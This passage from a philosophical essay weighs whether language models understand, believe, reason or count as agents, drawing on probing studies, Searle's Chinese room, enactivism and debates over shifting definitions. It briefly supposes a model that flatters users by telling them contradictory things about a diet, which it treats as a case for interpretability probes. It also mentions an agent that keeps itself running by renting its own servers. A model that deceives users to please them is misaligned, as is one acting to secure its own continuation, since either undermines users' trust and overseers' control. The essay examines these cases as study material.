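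Nobody can write down the whole state of the world that ordinary text describes, so the evidence from general language models is more piecemeal. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained probes on the activations of Llama-2, a model that learned only from text. The probes could place cities roughly where they belong on a map and historical events in roughly the right order. This shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that the model uses it requires interventions. Millière and Buckner still consider it controversial whether general language models use the structure of the real world as Othello-GPT uses the structure of the board.

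A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner also describe, looked at how language models handle syllogisms. For example, the argument that all mammals can fly and all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly, is valid even though its first premise and conclusion are false. The researchers found evidence of a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job, that handles such arguments in the same way whatever they are about. But other parts of the model, which carry its knowledge of the world, could override that circuit. If a model wrongly called the whale argument invalid, a behavioural test would record a failure of logic. The internal evidence suggests that the model may be able to reason correctly but that its knowledge of the world interferes.

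Many current systems write out a series of steps before they answer, which developers often call reasoning. We can't assume that these steps describe the process that produced the answer, so they are more behaviour for us to interpret. Writing them out does help models solve harder problems, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence from 2025 that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense.

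### What would count as a belief

A system could represent many things without believing any of them, just as a novelist can imagine a murder in detail without thinking it happened. To find a model's beliefs, we need to know which propositions it treats as true.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate, meaning that it generally tracks the truth. It should be coherent, so that a model that treats "Oslo is in Norway" as true also treats "Oslo is not in Norway" as false. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works across all subjects, including geography and medicine. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its output.

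Current methods don't meet this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would fail the same way. Millière and Buckner suggest that such probes detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

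This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found a model's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model has none. A probe can fail because the model has no beliefs to find or because the probe learned to detect something else. The four conditions are also so demanding that people might not fully meet them. Most of us have some inconsistent beliefs, and neuroscientists can't use a brain scan to determine what a person believes on every subject.

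A model's confidence is just as hard to measure. Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that the three usual methods are all unreliable. If you ask a model how sure it is, its answer depends partly on chance, because it selects each token at random from the likelier ones. If you ask the same question many times and count the answers, the count depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. The third method is to look at the probabilities the model gives to tokens, but these apply to particular words, while a belief is about what the words mean. A model might give "Paris" a probability of only 60 per cent because it could also begin its answer with "The capital is".

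Chalmers's response, also from 2025, is a programme he calls "propositional interpretability". A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or intending that something is the case. Chalmers wants researchers to identify "generalized" versions of these attitudes, without the features that may be peculiar to humans. For the coding agent, this would mean finding out that it treats "the date function is faulty" as true and "the tests pass" as a goal. Finding an activation pattern for dates or tests would not be enough, because the same pattern could occur whichever attitude the agent had.

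People who disagree about whether machines have minds can still work on the programme together. But it doesn't solve the problem that the negated sentences revealed, because researchers still need a way to tell whether a state means "this is true" or "this is what people usually write".

### We don't open people's heads

Turing's polite convention doesn't include a brain scan, so it may seem unfair to demand the equivalent from a machine.

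But the fact that we don't look inside people doesn't mean that we don't care what is there. Jones's method made a difference to what we thought of his chess, and Jones is human. When we talk to our neighbours, we can take for granted that nobody wrote their replies in advance. Block says that common sense and the experiments of cognitive psychologists both tell against the idea that people work like his machine. (He isn't sure what he would say if they turned out to. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us, in which case his machine would qualify after all.)

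A chatbot has learned from far more text than any person could read, so when it gives a familiar-sounding answer, we have less reason to rule out memory or a superficial pattern than we would with a child. This justifies extra tests, but it doesn't justify refusing to attribute any understanding or agency to the chatbot until researchers have explained the whole network. By that standard, we couldn't say that a dog wants food, because nobody has fully explained a dog's brain. We can also infer something about inner workings from behaviour, as Shieber's calculation shows, and some theorems about causal models in agents support a similar inference.

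Examining a system's internal states is most useful when its behaviour has two possible explanations. Suppose the model that may be flattering its users tells one of them that a diet works and another that it doesn't. If a belief-like state about the diet stays the same in both conversations, the model is telling at least one user something it doesn't believe. If the state changes with the user, the model may have no settled belief about the diet. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need a probe that still works when a sentence is negated.

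## Requiring a body, a life or consciousness

Suppose researchers had a probe that worked on negated sentences, and used it to show that a model keeps the same accurate, belief-like state about the diet whoever is asking. Some philosophers would still deny that the model believes or understands anything, because they think it lacks contact with the things its words are about, a life of its own to maintain, or conscious experience. These three requirements are easy to confuse because everyone we talk to meets all of them. But a bacterium is alive and has no words, and a robot with cameras might have contact with the world without being alive or feeling anything.

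### Answering in a language you don't know

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass other characters back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program with the same rules does only what he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

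Searle's argument has three premises: a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, understanding requires states that mean something, and rules about form never supply meaning by themselves. It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the program is. If Searle is right, this affects all three capacities, since a system can't think about causes, other people's beliefs or its own plans unless its states are about something.

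Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that an artefact with the brain's causal powers could think too. But he denies that anything could think just because it runs the right program. He compares simulating thought on a computer to simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Supporters of the reply disagree. Suppose the Chinese answers describe a childhood in Shanghai and a hatred of cheese, while the man following the rules grew up in Denver and loves cheese. The beliefs that would explain the answers aren't his, so perhaps they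 belong to a second mind sustained by his rule-following.

Searle thinks the reply assumes what it needs to prove, that there is any understanding behind the answers. That's a fair complaint, but his own story has a similar gap. The man's failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to, since no single neuron in Searle's brain understood English, though Searle did. His argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that rules about form can't supply meaning, which the story illustrates but doesn't prove.

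Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the room when running the program by hand would take so long. They estimate that a person working 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per calculation, would need around 500 million years to do what GPT-3 does when it summarises a short essay. Searle would need a few million lifetimes to produce the first symbol. His argument asks us to imagine what running the program would be like, and nobody can imagine that for a program this large. So it wouldn't be enough for Searle to reply, as Block did about his table of conversations, that the case only has to be possible.

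### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes his place. The other islander doesn't notice as long as they only make small talk. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

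Bender and Koller hold that meaning is the connection between words and what speakers want to communicate, which is usually about something other than words. They argue that a system that learns only from words can't learn meaning, because it has no access to what speakers want to communicate. Stevan Harnad had described a similar problem in 1990, in which someone tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language, but every unknown word is defined by other unknown words.

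The fact that a chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument. The chatbot's training text contains a great deal about bears, while the octopus had overheard only two people, and in any case their conclusion is about meaning, not the quality of the answers. If they are right, a system trained on text alone has no understanding of the causes or people the text describes. Their argument has little bearing on agency, and it doesn't rule out understanding in machines that learn from more than text. Many current models also train on images, so the argument doesn't clearly apply to them.

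Some philosophers reply that words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. You can talk about Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects your use of his name to people who knew him, and you would still be talking about him if much of what you believed about him were false. In a 2024 paper described by Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, provided the model counts as part of our linguistic community. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. One proposed answer is that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build it to continue our patterns of use. Another is that reference needs no such intention and mechanical repetition can pass it on.

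Even if one of these answers works, it shows only that the model's words mean something, not that the model understands them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a STOP sign doesn't understand English, and that its meaning comes from the people who put it there. They compare generative AI to a system that designs new road signs from traffic data. Such a system is more remarkable than a sign, but on their view the meaning still comes from us.

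### Can training connect a model to the world?

Mollo and Millière (2025) reply that text carries information about bears because people who have seen bears wrote some of it, and that human raters' preference for true answers can then select for internal states in the model that track the bears and not just the text. If so, a model doesn't need a body to represent bears. A body wouldn't be enough either, because a camera only adds input unless training selects for states that track what the camera is pointing at.

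Searle made a similar point when critics suggested putting his program into a robot with a camera. He answered that the camera's signals would just be more symbols to the man in the room. He concluded that no program could supply what was missing, whereas Mollo and Millière think a history of selection can.

One difficulty is that raters reward what they *believe* is true. When the raters were right, an internal state that tracked their opinions would earn the same reward as one that tracked the facts, and when they were wrong, it would earn more. Automatic checks help in some areas, since a faulty program crashes whatever anyone thinks of it, but no such check exists for most of what people say about their friends or about bears.

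Stoljar and Zhang (2025), as Millière and Buckner report their argument, start from the premise that thinking has to be rational. A language model's evidence consists entirely of facts about words, such as how probable "bananas" is in a given place. A conclusion about fruit doesn't follow from premises about words, so a model that drew one would be irrational. Stoljar and Zhang conclude that language models don't think about bananas, although they might think about the word "bananas". Their argument would rule out understanding causes in the world or other people's minds, but only for systems whose evidence is limited to language.

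Millière and Buckner find the argument less compelling if models can represent things beyond language. The comparison with sight shows why. When you see a banana, the light reaching your retina causes you to be in a state that is already about the banana. You don't infer that there is a banana from premises about your retina. The statistics of words may likewise cause a model to have states that are about bananas. Stoljar and Zhang would then have to show that the statistics are the model's premises, and not just part of how it came to have any premises.

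### Something to lose

Barandiaran and Almendros raise a different objection, about agency. They start from an idea shared by many definitions, that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They belong to the "enactive" school, which connects the mind with the way living things keep themselves going, and they set three requirements. An agent has to produce or sustain itself, which makes it a distinct individual. Things have to be good or bad for it, because it would fall apart without the right conditions. And it has to be the source of its own behaviour.

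Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what they do to that membrane and metabolism. The bacterium also adjusts its own movement to find more sugar. A hospital patient benefits when a nurse takes care of her, but the care isn't the patient's action, because the nurse is the source of it.

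Barandiaran and Almendros think ChatGPT clearly fails the conditions of sustaining itself and of having things be good or bad for it. It continues to exist because people maintain it, not because of anything it writes. It's even hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the weights, the text passing through them and hardware that could just as well run any other program. Engineers chose the measure of error used in training, and ChatGPT isn't at risk from anything it does. Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that models can often find a mistake in their own answer when asked, but don't notice it otherwise. This observation fits older chatbots better than current coding agents, which often correct themselves without being asked.

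It is less clear whether models meet the condition of being the source of their behaviour. A model responds to prompts, but when it runs as an agent, the harness feeds the model's own output back to it, so it partly creates the situation it responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros count this as partial success, but they still conclude that the model is a "library-that-talks" and not an agent.

Their argument would also rule out free will, if free will requires agency. It doesn't directly rule out causal understanding or theory of mind. It also doesn't exclude all machines, because they don't require metabolism. A person's habits can also sustain one another and give her standards of her own, as when someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get an argument right. A machine that developed and maintained a comparable identity might qualify as an agent.

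Some people think that machines already come close to being alive, because training "grows" a system and a data centre's use of electricity is a kind of metabolism. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects this because training only adjusts weights on fixed hardware to reduce an error that someone else defined, whereas an embryo builds itself. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, captures part of the enactive idea, because evaluation becomes part of how the system interacts with its environment. But on the enactive view, the standard of success has to come from the system's need to maintain itself.

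*OpenLife* (2026), which applies this tradition to LLM agents, defines life-like autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. An agent that kept itself running by earning the money to rent its own servers might meet that definition. An enactivist could object that paying rent isn't the same as producing oneself. But people also depend on others, such as farmers and doctors, so the enactivist would have to explain why the agent's dependence is of a different kind.

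### Is this still about agency?

A critic might say that the life requirement changes the meaning of "agent". Suppose two people watch the coding agent try a second repair when the first fails. They agree on everything it does and that it doesn't sustain itself. If only one of them calls it an agent, they may just be using the word in two senses, and Chalmers would tell them to distinguish those senses with subscripts.

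Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that we need their conditions to explain the difference between an action and a mere event. You act when you reach for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes you towards it. They think a system pursues a purpose only if things can go well or badly for it. Otherwise, its "goal" is only the result that other people want from it.

This is a substantive claim, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. But having your survival at stake doesn't seem to be what makes a goal yours. A hunger striker acts, and she acts against her own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she is preserving her identity as someone who stands by a cause. That is plausible, but it means that an identity made of habits and commitments can do the work that metabolism does for the bacterium. It is then an open question how much of such an identity an agent with lasting memory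 could have, and we can't answer it just by pointing out that the agent isn't alive. (Whether goals that come from a designer can be an agent's own is also a problem for theories of free will.)

### From life to consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth also appeals to life, but his conclusion is about consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If so, current AI systems aren't conscious, because they aren't living organisms. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the idea as the need for "skin in the game". An animal's ability to find its way or work out what others are thinking helps to keep it alive, whereas a similar ability in a machine has no connection to survival.

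Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely if development continues as it is, but that it becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. Others think that approaches based on computer chips will never produce consciousness, a view that *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) calls biological naturalism.

Critics ask which feature of living things is supposed to matter. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it isn't always clear what animals have that computers lack, or why it would make a difference. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. Defenders can answer that looking for a single feature is a mistake. Millière and Buckner report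 the defenders' argument that evolution has integrated thinking with the body's other functions, so that the same processes carry information, use energy and keep the organism alive. Copying one of these functions without the others might be impossible in practice. This explains why machine consciousness could be very hard to achieve, but not why it would be impossible in principle.

None of this shows that a machine can't understand causes or act. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that Seth himself separates intelligence, which is about doing, from consciousness, which is about being. His view counts against machine understanding or agency only if these capacities require consciousness.

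### Does understanding have to feel like anything?

One argument for that premise appeals to experience. A French speaker and someone who knows no French hear the same sounds when they listen to a French news broadcast, but the one who understands them has a very different experience. Perhaps, then, understanding is a kind of experience, and a system without experiences doesn't understand anything.

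But people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Many feel that they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. People can also understand something without feeling that they do. A doctor in a dreamless sleep, for example, still understands medicine. Experience may therefore be something that usually accompanies understanding in people, like the discomfort we feel when we meet evidence against our beliefs.

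Searle has an answer to the example of the doctor. In the 1990s he argued that a mental state doesn't have to be conscious, but it must be of a kind that could become conscious. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O if she doesn't know that they are the same thing. Searle thought no facts about her neurons or behaviour could determine which she wants, so the difference must lie in how things seem to her, or would seem if the want became conscious. An interpretationist would reply that her behaviour can determine it, for example if she reaches for the bottle marked "water" and ignores the one marked "H₂O". A representationalist would say she has one internal state for water and another for H₂O. If either is right, Searle's argument gives us no reason to require consciousness.

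A similar argument about willing is that a movement counts as yours only if you experience yourself as making it. Some patients with brain damage have a hand that seems to act on its own, and it may undo a button the patient has just fastened. The movement looks purposeful, but she doesn't experience it as something she is doing, and we don't blame her for it. But we could be discounting the movement because it works against everything else she wants, rather than because she doesn't experience making it. A driver who changes gear while deep in conversation may have no experience of deciding to, and we still say that she changed gear.

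If understanding and willing require consciousness, then an unconscious machine lacks all three capacities, however well it performs. But we can't tell from this requirement which machines are unconscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models probably aren't conscious, but many of those who share it think future systems could be. Someone who accepts the requirement could therefore expect machines to meet it one day, unless she also accepts the stricter kind of biological naturalism.

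*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) proposes a social condition, instead of consciousness, for moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for what one does. To make a commitment, you need a position in a practice where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences of being wrong. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the lawyer who relied on it must answer to the court. Fenoglio argues that no improvement in a model's abilities would change this by itself, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

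## Splitting the concepts, and testing a definition

A neurologist who has never had a migraine and a patient who gets one every month both understand migraines. Most people would want to know what the understanding is for before saying who understands migraines better. Pluralists think that "understanding", "reasoning" and "agency" each cover several capacities, which come in degrees and usually go together in healthy adults. A machine could have some of these capacities without the others, so a single yes or no is the wrong answer to the question of whether it understands.

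### One word, several capacities

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the abilities we associate with understanding a subject need not all come from one place in the system. It compares an LLM to a jury whose members keep changing. Each panel leaves notes on a table, and the next panel reads some of them, with varying competence. The verdict the jury eventually reaches doesn't directly express any single understanding of the case. We expect a person who can explain long division to be able to do it, and if she can't, we doubt that she understands it. But if a model's abilities don't share a source, its failure at one is weaker evidence about the others.

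All-or-nothing language also appears in official rules. Lin quotes two academic publishers that describe LLMs in their guidance as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He would rather ask which creative or critical tasks the publishers have in mind, and how reliably a given system does them.

Even human beliefs vary more than the single word suggests. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often have no account of who did it or why. Some philosophers think this state is halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests that we describe belief-like states on several scales, such as how far they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much feeling they carry. A model's state might combine freely with others and carry no feeling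 at all. (The philosopher Leonard Dung does something similar for agency, which he divides into several dimensions.)

Some words apply only if a thing is done in a certain way. We say that aeroplanes fly, but not that submarines swim. Shevlin gives a psychological example. Some people report having no mental images, yet they can still work out whether one drawn object is a rotated copy of another. We say they do this without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. He thinks "belief" is more like "fly", while "pain" and words for emotions are more like "swim". A critic who demands a particular inner process may therefore be right about one psychological word and wrong about another.

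*Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) explains why researchers would still disagree if they stopped asking about capacities and just listed a system's mechanisms, as pluralism can suggest they should. Rats will free a trapped cagemate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and some researchers call this empathy. Sceptics reply that to count as empathy, the rats' behaviour would have to track the other rat's distress much more closely. For example, a rat should move away if that would calm its cagemate. Those who see empathy in the rats answer that people fail this test too, as when someone hugs a friend who hates being touched. Researchers who switched to mechanisms would need to decide whether rats and humans share one, and they could disagree about that for just as long.

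Boyle would keep human capacities as starting points for inquiry. On her view, asking whether rats have empathy means asking whether scientists can explain and predict more by grouping rats' behavior with human behavior than by grouping it some other way. That is an empirical question, although it may take years to answer.

Sometimes a machine's capacity will need its own name. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, have little objection to engineers' use of "memory", which has a clear technical meaning. They worry more about "rich" terms such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", because psychologists still argue over when these apply to animals. They point out that machine vision could beat people at some medical imaging tasks and still make wild errors on images altered to fool it. A new word might describe that mixture better than "perception".

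### Three definitions of reasoning

You tell a friend that the bakery's lights are on whenever it is open, and that they are off now. She concludes that the bakery is closed. Most people would call this reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what makes it reasoning. Millière and Buckner compare several accounts, and three are enough to show how much depends on which account we choose.

Under Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", your friend is reasoning only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. If a hypnotist had arranged for her to think "the bakery is shut" whenever she heard about lights, she would have reached the same belief without reasoning.

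Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a less demanding process, the "bare inferential transition". Your friend's thoughts must have parts arranged like the words in a sentence, and she must move from one thought to the next by a logical rule that applies to any subject, not just bakeries. She doesn't have to appreciate her reasons or even be aware of the step.

Cameron Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for reasoning, partly to include animals. It requires neither sentence-like thoughts nor logical rules. An animal that uses a mental map to get round a blocked path can be reasoning, if it uses a general procedure that responds to how the situation is structured rather than repeating a memorised response.

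The evidence is the same for all three. Leading models can write valid step-by-step proofs for competition mathematics but can still fail on variations of old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a network on short programs such as a = 7, b = a, c = b, where the task was to find c. At first it used shortcuts that depended on the particular content. Later it learned to follow the chain step by step, whatever the letters and numbers were, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its internal states. They didn't train it on ordinary text, so the experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to follow such chains, but not that chatbots do.

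The case that LLMs reason is weak on Boghossian's definition, because it is controversial whether they have beliefs to use as premises. The question is open on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition. Wu's network used a procedure that ignored the subject matter, but it isn't clear that its internal states have sentence-like parts. Wu's network seems to meet Buckner's definition. The circuit for syllogisms that Kim and colleagues found suggests that LLMs sometimes meet it too, though their knowledge of the world can override the circuit.

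Someone who says that models don't reason may have good grounds for preferring Boghossian's definition. Or they may have adopted it because models were getting too close to meeting the others. Five questions help to tell a justified demanding definition from one that someone chose to protect a verdict:

1. Did people hold the definition before machines met a weaker one?
2. Do the ordinary adults, infants and animals that we credit with the capacity meet it?
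3. Would meeting it make a difference that anyone could detect?
4. Does it fit the purpose of the attribution, such as explaining behaviour, deciding what to trust or assigning blame?
5. Does it say what would count as meeting it?

Several of these resemble tests that Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, applies to arguments that dismiss a machine's performance as mere imitation. Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, thinks people have made the same mistake about bees.

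### Moving the goalposts

According to a saying that goes back to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Many people treated chess as a mark of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and as mere calculation afterwards. Gilestro sees the same shift with Go, professional exams and the Turing test.

Adding a requirement after a machine has passed a test can be fair, even though it looks like cheating. Before computers, every strong chess player was a person who could also hold a conversation and plan a holiday, so strong chess was good evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it couldn't do anything else. People who then stopped treating chess as evidence of general intelligence had learned that it was possible to play strong chess without it. Anyone who adds a requirement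 after a machine has passed should be able to say what they learned from its success, apart from the fact that a machine succeeded.

Some sceptics set out their definitions before chatbots did well. Searle published his Chinese room in 1980 and Block his look-up machine in 1981, when no computer could hold much of a conversation. The Taking Condition dates from 2014, years before ChatGPT. These philosophers weren't changing their definitions in response to a chatbot's success, though their definitions could still be wrong.

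### Would we pass?

Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an inflated picture of ourselves. We can make this mistake with reasoning, since people are themselves more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same weakness in LLMs, which also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. A definition of reasoning that required never letting the subject matter interfere with the logic would exclude most adults as well as the models.

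The Taking Condition has trouble with animals and infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that kea, large parrots from New Zealand, solve problems by a kind of statistical inference that isn't limited to one type of task. A defender of the condition can answer that kea don't reason, because they don't take anything to justify a conclusion. That answer is consistent, but it weakens the claim that machines can't reason. Failing the condition would only put a machine in the same position as kea, and people who say that machines can't reason usually mean something more damning.

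Gilestro cites a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues as an example of a double standard. The researchers asked six models and a group of non-experts to judge how credible various news sources were. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while the people did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, because it rested on associations between words. That may be so, but someone should also ask what the people's judgements rested on, and whether it was any better.

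Asking this question does not catch every bad definition. Every animal we credit with reasoning has neurons, so someone who wanted to exclude machines could require neurons and apply that requirement consistently.

### A difference someone could detect

Requiring neurons is unjustified because nobody has said what they contribute to reasoning that other parts couldn't. Gilestro makes a similar complaint about "real understanding", using Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to explain the evidence.

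Suppose a critic says that a model does everything an understanding person would do but lacks some further ingredient, E. Bayes' rule tells us how evidence should change the odds that the model has E:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with E ÷ probability of the evidence without E)

If the model would behave the same way and have the same internal workings with or without E, the fraction is always 1, so someone who starts with odds of one to nine will keep those odds after any experiment. Gilestro compares E to the "vital force" that people once thought living things contained. He has no objection to unobservable things that have effects, such as electrons, which influence how charged objects behave.

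Block's objection to the look-up machine survives this test, because an engineer could open the machine and find the list. The Taking Condition can survive it too. If your friend takes the lights to justify her conclusion, she should give up that justification when you tell her the baker often works in the dark. If a critic predicts that a model will go on treating the lights as proof, we can check that prediction. But a critic who says that the model could revise its conclusions just as she does, by the same kind of inner process, and still not "take" anything to justify them has gone back to E.

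Ockham's razor doesn't prove that people or machines lack E. Some facts might make no difference to any evidence, and Gilestro leaves consciousness out of his argument. But a critic who says that people have E and machines don't is claiming to know something that, by their own account, no evidence could support.

Sceptics have their own principle of simplicity. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His terrier had learned by trial and error to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, which looked clever to anyone who hadn't watched it learn. By the same rule, if pattern matching and reasoning would both explain what a model does, we should prefer pattern matching.

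The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists had taken this kind of caution too far. He used the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour in advance. When two related species act alike in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Under Morgan's canon, we would instead prefer the explanation that involves the less sophisticated process. De Waal's argument depends on the species being related, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have no ancestors in common with us, but his objection to deciding in advance still applies.

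It's better to find a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour. In a 2017 experiment that Gilestro describes, Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator move a ball to a target for sugar water. The demonstrator had moved one of the more distant balls. If the bees were simply copying, they should have chosen the same ball when they were alone, but they rolled the nearest one. Morgan's canon favours the simpler process only if it explains what the animal did, and plain copying doesn't explain why the bees chose a different ball.

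### What the word is for

Boyle uses some bears on a group of Alaskan islands to show that classification depends on what a science is trying to explain. The bears descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either, but they are brown and live as brown bears do. They count as polar bears by a geneticist's standard but not by an ecologist's, and the two scientists aren't contradicting each other.

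The same holds for reasoning. Suppose an engineer wants to explain why the coding agent still finds the fault after someone has renamed everything in the program. A procedure that doesn't depend on the names would explain this, whether or not the agent appreciates its own reasons. A user deciding whether to trust the repair needs to know how often the agent succeeds on unfamiliar programs and whether it catches its own mistakes. The Taking Condition is much more plausible as a requirement for blame than for explanation. We blame an accountant for a bad decision partly because she could have seen that the figures didn't support it.

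People make mistakes when they use the word for one purpose and draw conclusions about another. Shevlin and Halina point out that engineers call some systems "intrinsically motivated" in a technical sense, which a reader could easily take to mean that they have desires or even moral responsibility. A company could exploit the same confusion by using the loosest sense of "reasoning" in its advertisements and the strictest in court. Shevlin notes that legal institutions often set working standards for difficult notions, such as causation and free will, without settling the philosophy. They can do this because they know what the standard is for.

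### Saying what would change your mind

Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving as they have for the past five years, and to say at what point they would admit that the models' behaviour is no longer mimicry. They must propose a test that someone could in principle run, with a measurable result. The test must apply equally to humans and animals, and the sceptics must commit to it before seeing the results.

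His main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that intelligence requires engaging with meanings, that LLMs work only on the formal structure of texts, and that they therefore have no intelligence, however well they perform. Gilestro says that Floridi never specifies an observation that would show a model engaging with meanings. He compares this to Thomas Jefferson's treatment of Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston when her poems came out in 1773. Eighteen prominent men had questioned her before vouching that she had written them. Jefferson conceded that religion had produced Wheatley, but said that it "could not produce a poet". Nothing in his remark suggests a poem that would have changed his mind. (Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and not the wrongs involved.)

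Experiments cannot refute a definition, so it would be unfair to ask Floridi for evidence against his definition of intelligence. But his claim that LLMs work only on form is meant to be factual. The experiments on internal representations could count for or against it only if he said what engaging with meaning would look like.

Gilestro asks only for a test that is possible in principle, so a definition can meet his demand before anyone has a method that works. Herrmann and Levinstein say clearly what a belief-like state would be, although current probes can't establish that a model has one. Similarly, astronomers could define a planet orbiting another star long before they had telescopes that could find one. The Taking Condition does less well because it isn't obvious what "taking" involves beyond revising conclusions in the right way, though its defenders could improve it by explaining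 this.

### Does splitting make denial impossible?

Critics can complain that pluralism makes it impossible for a machine to fail. When a model doesn't meet one definition of reasoning, a pluralist offers a weaker one, and definitions can be weakened until even a thermostat meets them. Meanwhile the public hears that AI can reason. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI research has a history of mistaking its artefacts for theories of cognition or even for minds, and a supply of easy definitions would encourage that mistake.

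A pluralist can reply that splitting a concept gives critics more claims to deny. Someone who accepts that a model reasons in Buckner's minimal sense can still deny that it meets the Taking Condition, and Chalmers's subscripts distinguish the two claims. Narrow denials are also easier to establish. It is very hard to show that a model understands nothing, but Tom could show in an afternoon that it attributes the broken glass to the fall when the pan broke it.

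The critics are right that there has to be a lower limit, and we can find one by applying the five questions to lenient definitions. We can ask whether anything that plainly lacks the capacity would meet the definition. A thermostat would, for example, if wanting meant only keeping something at a set level. We can also ask whether attributing the capacity helps us explain anything. Shevlin suspects that what a chess computer's "beliefs" share with ours is too general to be much use, because they concern only the game. An LLM's belief-like states cover almost every subject people write about, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions, so he thinks a category that includes both humans and LLMs might be useful.

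Gilestro's own definition of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, needs the same scrutiny. He counts mathematics, conversation and fiction as different environments, but admits that a sceptic could reasonably call them all one environment, text. That objection is weaker for an agent that also runs programs and uses other tools, and he makes his strongest claims about such agents.

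Subscripts won't help someone who reads only the headline. If a company says its model "reasons" and means that the model writes out some steps before it answers, the company should say so.

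## Causal understanding: can it be learned from text?

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted causal questions into three levels and argued that the learning machines of the time could handle only the lowest. Language models now talk fluently about causes, but if his argument applies to them, they can't work out what would happen if somebody changed something. Whether it applies depends on what kind of information text contains.

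### Seeing, doing and imagining

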